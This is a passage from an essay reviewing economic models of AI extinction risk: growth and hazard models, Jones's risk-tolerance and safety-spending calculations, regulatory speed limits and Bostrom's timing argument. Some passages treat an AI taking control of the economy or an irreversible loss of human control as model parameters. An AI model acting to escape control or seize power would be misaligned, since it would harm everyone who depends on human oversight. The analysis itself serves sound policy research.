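A rough count of deaths supports both judgements. If advanced AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a four-year delay would lead to 240 million more deaths, equal to 3% of the world's population. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the delay would be worthwhile on this count if it brought that chance below 7%. A 400-year delay would lead to 24 billion more deaths, three times the number of people alive today, so it would not be worthwhile on this count even if it removed the whole risk to them. Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, by contrast, would justify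 a 400-year delay for even a slightly better chance of a billion-year future.

In November 2026 Buterin supported a slower build-up of data centres, a narrower measure than the proposals to pace AI laboratories. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that he argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years (probably sooner) what larger ones could do in two. The world could use the extra time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Buterin also thought slowing AI by a year would delay science by much less than a year, because research depends on many other things.

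Defensive work such as making vaccines and maintaining software depends on many things besides AI, so it could continue at nearly the same speed while AI advanced more slowly. But existing models can find software flaws faster than many maintainers can repair them, so two more years would help those maintainers only if they also got more people, more money or better repair tools.

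## A growth model in which faster progress lowers total risk

Buterin wants people to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner study a simpler change, in which every technology arrives sooner but in the same order. They argue that this would usually improve humanity's chance of surviving in the long run, even if it made the next few decades more dangerous. Unlike Andreessen, they take the danger of extinction seriously, and they argue that speed is often the best way to reduce it.

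Aschenbrenner began the work alone at Columbia University, with Trammell as a mentor. He wrote the first draft, *Existential Risk and Growth*, in 2019, and a 2020 version with the same title kept its main conclusions. Trammell later became a co-author, and the two replaced most of the model. Their latest version dates from December 2025.

### Less time at each dangerous stage

Let δ be the hazard rate. The chance of surviving is

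S = e^(−∫δ dt),

where the integral is the cumulative risk, X. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that δ depends only on A, the level of technology. A world with engineered viruses and no good vaccines has one hazard rate, and a world with both has another.

The cumulative risk can then be added up over levels of technology instead of over years. If technology passes level A at speed v(A), it takes a time of dA/v(A) to cross a small stretch dA. Therefore

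X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA.

Speed is in the denominator, so doubling the speed at every level halves the cumulative risk, whatever the hazard is at each level.

For example, suppose the next stretch of technological development takes 100 years and has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year. The cumulative risk is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. If the same development takes 50 years, the cumulative risk falls to 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe to 9.5%, because people face the same annual hazard for half as many years.

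This holds even if the hazard rises along the way. Faster progress then brings the more dangerous years forward, and people living through them will think that speed has made the world less safe. In Aschenbrenner's first draft, observers could think this for hundreds of years. Speed would have raised the annual risk during that time, but not the total risk, because people were going to pass through the dangerous stages anyway.

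The argument also covers the possibility that humanity is doomed. Unless the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough, the cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed. If the cumulative risk is finite, speed reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration either lowers the risk or makes no difference, as long as the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology.

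That conclusion is about the chance of never suffering a catastrophe, but people may also care how long humanity lasts before one. If a world moved quickly from a constant hazard of 0.01% a year to a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year, its life expectancy would fall by 90%, though its chance of surviving forever would be zero either way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy in this way.

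In the simple model, doubling the speed halves the cumulative risk however high the peak of danger is. This contradicts a participant's suggestion, in an online discussion of the early draft, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, that the argument breaks down if the peak is high enough. But halving a cumulative risk of 10 raises the chance of survival only from 0.005% to 0.7%. Someone facing those odds might reasonably prefer thousands of fairly safe years before the peak to crossing it quickly.

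### Stagnation and temporary slowdowns

Any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe, so stopping technology forever would be safe only if the world already carried no risk. Aschenbrenner concluded in the magazine Works in Progress that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", a line he quotes in *The Risks of Stagnation*.

Returning to an earlier, safer level of technology would not reduce risk for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The annual risk might fall, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the Cold War's standoffs again. If this happened often enough, it would presumably end in catastrophe at some point.

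This is a strong argument against stopping all technology permanently. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that halting technology does not keep society as it is, but adds that people who accept this can still disagree about whether to speed up, develop protective technologies first, or stop AI.

The argument is much weaker against a short pause. In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the present hazard rate at 0.1% a year and humanity's chance of long-run survival at about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year halt would lower it by about as much. If survival is all that matters, the halt would therefore be worthwhile as long as people used it to reduce the rest of the cumulative risk by a little over 2%.

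It also matters whether the gain from faster growth lasts. Aschenbrenner's first draft compares two periods of faster growth, both caused by faster population growth, which provides more people to have ideas. In the first, the population grows by 2% a year instead of 1% for 30 years, and the economy stays larger for good. This raises humanity's chance of long-run survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. In the second, the population grows by 2% a year for 40 years and then not at all for 40 years, ending up the size it would have been anyway. This lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, because the world faces more danger for a time and reaches safety no sooner.

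A slump followed by a full recovery slightly raises the chance of survival. So even in a model where faster growth generally lowers risk, a temporary pause can also lower it if the danger is still rising and the economy catches up afterwards.

### When speed itself is dangerous

So far the example has included only state risk. Suppose that developing the same technologies also carries a transition risk of 0.1, because some of the new inventions might go wrong as soon as people try them. The effect of doubling the speed on total risk then depends on how the extra speed changes the transition risk.

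| | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Double speed, transition risk unchanged | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Double speed, transition risk doubles | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Double speed, transition risk triples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 33% |

The transition risk stays the same if each invention is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, as the economist Charles Jones assumes in his models of AI risk. But haste could make each invention more dangerous, for instance if engineers had less time to test one system before building the next. Doubling the speed makes catastrophe more likely in this example if it more than doubles the transition risk.

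In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general case, the annual hazard from new inventions is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ, so doubling the speed multiplies the total transition risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total falls if ζ is below 1, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises if ζ is above 1. In the last row of the table, ζ is about 2.6. Nobody has measured ζ for any dangerous technology.

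The latest version gives more prominence to the possibility that faster growth increases risk. In December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly or if speed is itself dangerous. A year later, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) focused instead on the growth rate that minimizes risk, which they say is "typically positive" and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which they have to choose between wealth and safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, the safest rate can be finite when speed adds to transition risk, but is always positive if there is any state risk.

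The safest speed can be above zero and still be slower than today's. Suppose the transition risk in the example triples with each doubling of speed. The safest speed is then about 9% faster than the present one. If the state risk were a tenth as large, or 0.02% a year, the safest speed would be less than half the present one. 2PM tells executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" and that they must outrun it, but this is good advice only if the world is moving more slowly than its safest speed.

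### Richer societies pay more for safety

The simple model does not explain why the hazard would ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous for a century, it looks naive to hope that more of it will make the world safe. They explain the fall by arguing that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, because they have better lives to lose.

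Economists have noticed a similar pattern in pollution, which often rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people can afford to care about clean air. They call this rise and fall an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose an existential risk Kuznets curve, using the hazard function

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

Here δ̄ is a constant, A is the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the fraction it consumes. The remaining fraction, 1 − x, is what society gives up for safety, including the benefits it loses by banning dangerous products. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds to the danger, and β measures how quickly sacrifices reduce it.

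The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. With these values, if technology doubles what people could consume and they consume all of it, the hazard doubles. If they consume half of it, they are as well off as before, and the hazard is 2 × (1/2)², or half its old level. If they consume 70% of it, they are 40% better off than before and the hazard is about 2% lower. In this model, technology can make people richer and safer at once whenever β is greater than α.

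Whether people choose to be safer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. When γ is 1.5, doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity has a chance of surviving for ever if γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or less, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that they never buy enough safety. Most estimates put γ above 1, but economists infer them from evidence like share prices and working hours, which may not show how societies would respond to a threat of extinction.

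The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard reaches about 0.1% a year by the present, a figure taken from the Stern Review, and keeps rising for roughly another 25 years, to a little under 0.2%. Only then does society start giving up consumption to reduce the hazard, and it gives up more and more as the hazard declines. The rate of decline eventually settles at 0.4% a year, at which the hazard takes over 170 years to halve.

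Faster growth reduces risk in this model by getting society through the dangerous levels of technology sooner, and it can also make each level safer. People who expect a richer future have more to protect, so they may start making sacrifices for safety at a lower level of technology. None of this requires them to be longtermists. The simulated society discounts the future by 2% a year, so happiness in 200 years counts less than a fiftieth as much as happiness today.

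A century after the peak, the simulated society is giving up more than two-thirds of its potential consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore say that their paper is not an argument against regulation, since growth reduces risk partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. They add that if Andreessen thinks society should never give up much consumption for safety, their paper does not support that view.

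Sacrifices for safety also affect transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once society is making them, a brief acceleration lowers total transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is looser than the earlier limit of 1. Faster development makes society more cautious, and a single precaution can protect against several experiments. For example, testing sewage for new viruses costs the same however many laboratories are working on them. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates the savings from sharing. The looser limit also applies only after society has begun making sacrifices, which is still about 25 years away in their simulation.

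### How the model changed

In Aschenbrenner's first draft, workers and scientists made either consumer goods or safety goods. The hazard was proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is the total output of consumer goods and H that of safety goods. If ε is greater than β, doubling both kinds of output increases the danger, so society has to keep moving people into safety work. If ε is much greater than β, a catastrophe is certain whatever society does, even if it moves almost everyone into safety work. Aschenbrenner found this case "surprisingly possible", given how quickly research seems to run into diminishing returns.

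The newer model does not need a growing population or separate industries. Technology improves at a given rate, and society decides only how much to give up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, which rules out a world where no bearable sacrifice could ever reduce the danger. They reason that growth could not change the outcome in such a world. The assumption is sensible for studying whether growth helps, but it is not evidence that β is greater than α in the real world.

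The newer model also at least partly answers an objection from Thorstad. According to *Summary*, an outline of his paper, he objected that the first model makes the hazard depend on consumption, while in reality it seems to come from technology. The newer model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this meets the criticism.

Both simulations put today's hazard at 0.1% a year. In the first draft, the hazard keeps rising for centuries, and humanity's chance of survival is about 19%. In the 2024 version, the hazard peaks within decades, and the chance of survival is 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of their values partly to make the graph clear, so neither simulation is a forecast. The urgency of safety depends largely on the shape of the curve, and we can't yet infer that shape from history. As Aschenbrenner wrote of his own model, a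 rise in hazard over the past century fits the theory but doesn't test it.

### Safety work that doesn't speed up

The result that speed reduces state risk holds when everything that affects the hazard accelerates together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which one safeguard does not speed up with the rest. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with time. This factor might represent laws and habits that improve over the years, however quickly inventors work.

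Suppose the factor is (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−1.5) and the cumulative risk is 2, which leaves about a 14% chance of survival. If technology instead grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

Whether an acceleration is safe therefore depends on which safeguards would keep up. Better computers can help chemists design vaccines sooner, so vaccine development might speed up with the rest of technology. But international treaties can take years to negotiate, and some side effects of a drug appear only after patients have taken it for a long time. Buterin's proposal avoids some of this problem by speeding up safeguards specifically, though he would have to identify the right ones.

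### Whether governments would respond

Where the model includes policy, a single planner chooses how much of the world's consumption to give up for safety. Real governments have much weaker reasons to do so, because a country that pays to protect everyone receives only a small part of the benefit. Countries also create dangers because they fear one another. They have built thousands of nuclear weapons, which a planner responsible for the whole world would have no use for.

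Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that spending on existential safety is far below the best level, even for people who discount the future at an ordinary rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite them and accept that such policy failures could weaken or overturn their own result. But they think a failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer, more careful society sooner. Aschenbrenner's draft adds that over centuries governments may at least aim at the best policy, so that policy would be a rough guide to what they eventually do.

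This reply is more convincing for pollution than for weapons. Rich countries generally have cleaner air than countries still industrializing. But they can also afford larger armies, and a government afraid of its rival may spend its new wealth on whatever it thinks will keep it ahead. Growth would then increase both the danger and people's willingness to pay for safety.

Companies can face the same problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on the size of the market. Mergers and cautious public projects can sometimes improve the outcome. Firms in such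 a race do not choose the balance between safety and consumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report on whether faster science is worth its dangers, discusses Aschenbrenner's 2020 model and an earlier one by Jones. It accepts that faster growth might reduce total risk by shortening the dangerous period. But both models include a wealth effect, in which societies give safety increasing priority as they grow richer, and the report infers from this that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth, other things being equal. Aschenbrenner's own draft says that people who work on safety now could have an unusually large effect because so few people do.

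### How Cowen and Pethokoukis used the result

The economist Tyler Cowen, who has long argued for the moral importance of economic growth, helped bring the paper to a wider audience through his blog. He had already written in Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019) that good institutions promote both growth and safety, and that improving them is enough in most real cases. He offered no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict.

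Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer him a partial one, arguing that the conflict often disappears over a long enough period. They thank him for his comments on the paper. When the latest version appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reprinted the abstract and added only "Self-recommending", which praises the paper without claiming that it settles what to do about AI.

James Pethokoukis, a policy writer who favours economic growth, went much further. In *AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, he explained the paper's two mechanisms and then applied them to AI. He wrote that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the danger. He ended by suggesting that slowing AI might be the biggest risk.

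His quotation from the paper's introduction ends with a sentence that the introduction does not contain, about managing risks "rather than trying to slow down progress". Trammell and Aschenbrenner do write there that concern for survival should typically favour speed. But in their conclusion they support well-targeted measures against risk that do little to slow general progress. A pause on the most advanced AI models might be such a measure, depending on how much other technology relies on them.

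Pethokoukis also reports that Aschenbrenner sees extreme risks in racing through an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves AI. This is consistent with the paper, because someone can want faster growth in general and still fear rushing through one especially dangerous stage.

### Speeding up AI alone

Pethokoukis's ten steps give the right answer if the hazard depends only on which step developers have reached, but the answer can change if safety research also reduces the hazard. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles with each step, so the last step is 512 times as dangerous as the first. Suppose also that safety research halves the hazard every two years, however quickly developers take the steps.

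| | Ten steps in 5 years | Ten steps in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research achieves nothing | 40% chance of catastrophe | 87% |
| Safety research halves the hazard every two years | 12% | 2% |

If safety research achieves nothing, the slow path is much worse because people spend four times as long at every step. If safety research halves the hazard every two years, the slow path is much better because researchers have had 18 years to prepare by the time the most dangerous step begins. Pethokoukis's own example of a danger that declined is nuclear weapons, whose safety protocols and controls improved over time. Engineers made existing bombs safer, so the example is a reason to value time for safety work as well as progress to the next invention.

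An accelerationist could answer that speeding up AI is close to speeding up everything, because AI might speed up medicine, computer security and AI safety research. This is the best way to connect the paper to AI policy, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result would then apply only if safeguards sped up about as much as dangers. That condition could fail if, for example, AI wrote safety tests quickly but governments still took years to agree on who must run them.

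In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, counted risk the same way for AI alone. Gan modelled the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the research group that wants to delay superintelligence, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the total risk.

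One policy in the model reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, which leaves less for building stronger AI and lengthens the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the policy raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. But Gan also tried ten versions in which safety research works to some extent, and in those the policy lowered the chance by 15 to 71 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

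In Gan's model, a pause can reduce the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. If developers pause for 12 months at the start, when their AI is still relatively safe, but keep acquiring computers, they later move through the more dangerous stages faster. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points. The delay and catch-up resemble the slump and recovery in Aschenbrenner's first draft. A pause that began after about the 13th month would raise the risk by holding the world at a more dangerous stage. Even the early pause could backfire if hurrying to catch up made each advance more dangerous.

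## Jones's model of how much extinction risk prosperity is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for conditions under which faster growth also makes people safer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones instead considers a case in which AI makes people richer but might kill everyone, and asks how much of that risk they should accept. His answers in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) range from no risk to a chance of extinction above 90%, depending on the assumptions.

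### When to stop

In Jones's model, a planner decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone and raises everyone's consumption by about 10%, compared with 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Jones admits he made up the 1% risk, and he also tries 2%. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

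If g is the growth rate and δ the hazard rate, T years of AI multiply consumption by e^(gT) and leave a chance of survival of e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(c),

where c is consumption afterwards and u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of it. Being dead counts as zero. The best time to stop is when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 today, because a typical American estimate for a year of life is $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

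At the start, another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption. The expected loss is 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain, so the planner goes ahead. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% and the planner would never switch the AI on.

As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable, so they have more to lose. With a hazard rate of 1%, the planner stops when this value, v, reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

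When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If we count today's consumption as 1, then v(c) = 6 + ln c. For v(c) to reach 10, ln c must rise to 4, which means consumption must grow to about 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by three quarters, and v(c) = 7c − 1. People are only 57% richer when v(c) reaches 10, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. When γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

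The results differ so much because logarithmic utility has no upper limit. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, about 0.7 on a scale where life today scores 6, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and no amount of wealth can bring the total above 7, so the planner would be risking all existing wellbeing to gain at most a sixth more.

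Most estimates of γ are above 1. Jones also finds logarithmic utility (γ = 1) unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But even a planner with logarithmic utility would not start when the hazard rate is 2%, so an accelerationist who relies on this model must assume both a low γ and a low risk.

The risk people would accept also depends on their income. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a hazard rate of up to 4% a year in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. By this reasoning, rich technology investors should be among the most cautious people. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people. An accelerationist could reply that faster growth mainly benefits the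 poor, who have more reason to accept the risk, although AI companies haven't asked them whether they do.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, all the extinction risk comes at launch, and the planner chooses between launching the AI and never having it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the largest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

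| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1%. At a combined rate of 2%, an endless stream of years like this one is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5% and raises the value of the stream to about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so the planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became any richer.

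This calculation does not depend on γ, because people gain extra years at their current standard of living. A second century of life can be as good as the first, whereas a fourth television adds little for someone who already has three. Jones also treats a death from AI like a death from cancer, so only a person's total risk of dying matters.

Life extension is the model's best argument for speed, and it is also the main benefit in Bostrom's 2026 paper. But the argument assumes that people can get longer lives only by taking the risk. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate by 2070 anyway, launching the AI now would bring that benefit forward by a few decades, which is worth much less than gaining it permanently. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view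 could justify accepting less risk.

Jones also acknowledges that it may be best to wait while people make AI safer. An EA Forum post that extends his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, lets the planner pause. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing first is sometimes best.

### What future generations add

In Jones's first model, the size of the future doesn't affect how much extinction risk is worth accepting. A larger population or a lower discount rate increases the loss from extinction and the gain from growth in the same proportion. Bostrom's 2003 argument gave the opposite result because he assumed that a delayed civilization would eventually get everything a faster one would, whereas in Jones's first model a society that refuses the AI stays poorer forever.

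The second model adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born. If AI brings only wealth and γ is above 1, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives more weight to the distant future. This is because ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off as infinite consumption could.

If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future has the opposite effect, and the planner accepts an extinction risk of over 90%. This is because the birth rate stays fixed while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. Jones checks this with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that.

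That argument is weaker than it looks, because the gain comes from having more people alive at once. If births fell enough to keep the population the same as lives got longer, total wellbeing in each year would not change and this planner would accept no risk. Someone who values longer lives for the sake of the people living them would need to count wellbeing differently.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

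In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to reduce the danger. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita. During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

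In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time puts the best spending level between 5.9% and 29.5% of GDP.

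Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, generally because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. It would also be zero if the risk were 0.12%, as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project estimated, and everything else were as in the main example.

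Only the 29.5% result gives any weight to future generations, and it counts just one, the same size as the present one. People therefore don't need to be longtermists to support large safety budgets. The model's weak point is its figure for how much safety the money would buy, which Jones had to guess. Spending 15.8% of GDP would cost about $13,000 per American each year, and AI safety research could hardly absorb that much quickly.

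An accelerationist can support this spending without wanting AI to slow down. But the pandemic sacrifice was mostly lost economic activity, so Jones's reasoning could also justify a slowdown that cost 1% of GDP, if it reduced the risk as much as spending the same amount would.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that takes control of the economy and might kill everyone immediately. They suppose that consumption grows by 1.75% a year without the takeover and that growth could reach 30% with it. If γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, the takeover is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is about 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% when γ is 2.

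These limits fall much faster than Jones's as γ rises, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life today. They assume that life has no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people now consume 47,000 times that minimum. Nobody could survive on 1/47,000 of today's consumption. When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Putting six into their formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

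Their finding that curvature matters a great deal still holds after this change, but 0.28% is too low to use as a safety standard. Their main calculations also leave out any effect of AI on ordinary death rates, and that effect is why Jones's planner accepted large risks even when γ was 3.

They also estimate that, even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because, at 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years. The planner would therefore stay about seven years behind the path that consumption would otherwise have followed.

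Growiec and Prettner count average wellbeing at each date, so a larger future population does not by itself increase what could be gained or lost, though they show that a lower discount rate can represent population growth. A more patient planner, who has a lower discount rate, can accept more risk. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% a year to 88% at 0.2%, because a patient planner also cares more about the centuries of wealth that would follow success.

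### Waiting to find out

Jones's planner knows how dangerous the AI is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a planner who has to find out how dangerous a new technology is and decide when each sector of the economy should adopt it. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. The disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up afterwards.

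Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, it falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years and to 3% after 40. The planner adopts the technology first where it could do the least harm, and moves on to more dangerous uses as the probability falls.

At the start, the chance that a disaster strikes within a year and traps a given sector is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. In the least dangerous sector, the damage would cancel out all future output, which is worth 50 times a year's output today, so the expected loss is 25% of a year's output. The planner waits until the new technology's benefit exceeds the expected loss, which shrinks with each year that passes without a disaster.

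If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. At 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the planner keeps it out of the most dangerous sectors for longer. The least dangerous sectors should still adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18.

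The 60-year figure depends heavily on the discount rate of 4% a year. Because the damage grows by 3.8% a year, discounting barely reduces it, and the estimated total from a disaster is enormous. At the 10% growth in Jones's model, the calculation would give no finite answer, since growth would exceed the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

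Their planner is cautious because some sectors could not undo their choice to adopt the technology. Curvature plays no part, since an extra dollar always has the same value in the model. Future generations count only as part of a single household that lives forever and discounts the future. Companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to other people. A tax could slow them down, or a regulator could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looked safer.

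In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting is informative because they assume that evidence of a coming disaster arrives equally fast however many sectors use the technology. They defend this by saying that people can often recognize possible misuses before a technology is widespread, but they concede that early adoption might speed up learning.

An accelerationist would dispute the assumption, since engineers learn about many faults only by using a machine. Gans (2024) examines how fast people should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. If people learn mostly from use, faster adoption can be safer because they find problems sooner, especially if they can easily withdraw the technology. For example, researchers learned from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face how large groups of agents might cooperate, which they could hardly have learned without running such groups.

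Learning from use works less well as the possible disaster gets bigger, since nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Small trials may reveal a danger in time, but only if it first appears on a small scale.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company may know more about the technology than the regulator does, but it cares too little about the harm or too much about the gains.

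They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows, by capping how far the technology can advance in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows, it probably has reason to worry. Because the company is more willing to take risks than the public, the public benefits from its restraint.

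The guarantee is about the worst case, so the speed limit can cause unnecessary delay in better ones. A company that has discovered its technology is safe must still wait until the regulator has evidence of this. An accelerationist could also point out that the proof assumes companies are never more cautious than the public. A company that fears lawsuits might hold back a useful medical system, and a speed limit would not make it release the system sooner.

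Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how fast AI should advance, but they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and developers have learned a lot from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. They add that slower scaling can also give people time to reduce the danger, and that their result still holds when it does.

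Their model discounts later benefits and harms, stops at a final date, and does not distinguish people alive now from those born later, so it cannot show how much delay a longtermist should accept. It does address the accelerationist fear that temporary controls become permanent. A regulator who shares the public's interests would have no reason to abandon the policy of raising the cap as evidence of safety comes in. But the proof does not cover a regulator who wants to keep power over the industry and so might have a reason to abandon that policy.

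## Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence

In Jones's models, the prospect of longer lives justified much larger risks than the prospect of wealth did. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom bases his analysis on the prospect of longer lives. He counts only the interests of people now alive and asks when they should want developers to launch superintelligence.

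In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the disease is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. He answers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. Unlike Andreessen, who calls delay murder, Bostrom treats deaths from waiting and deaths from AI as the same kind of loss and tries to minimize the total.

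### Where the 97% comes from

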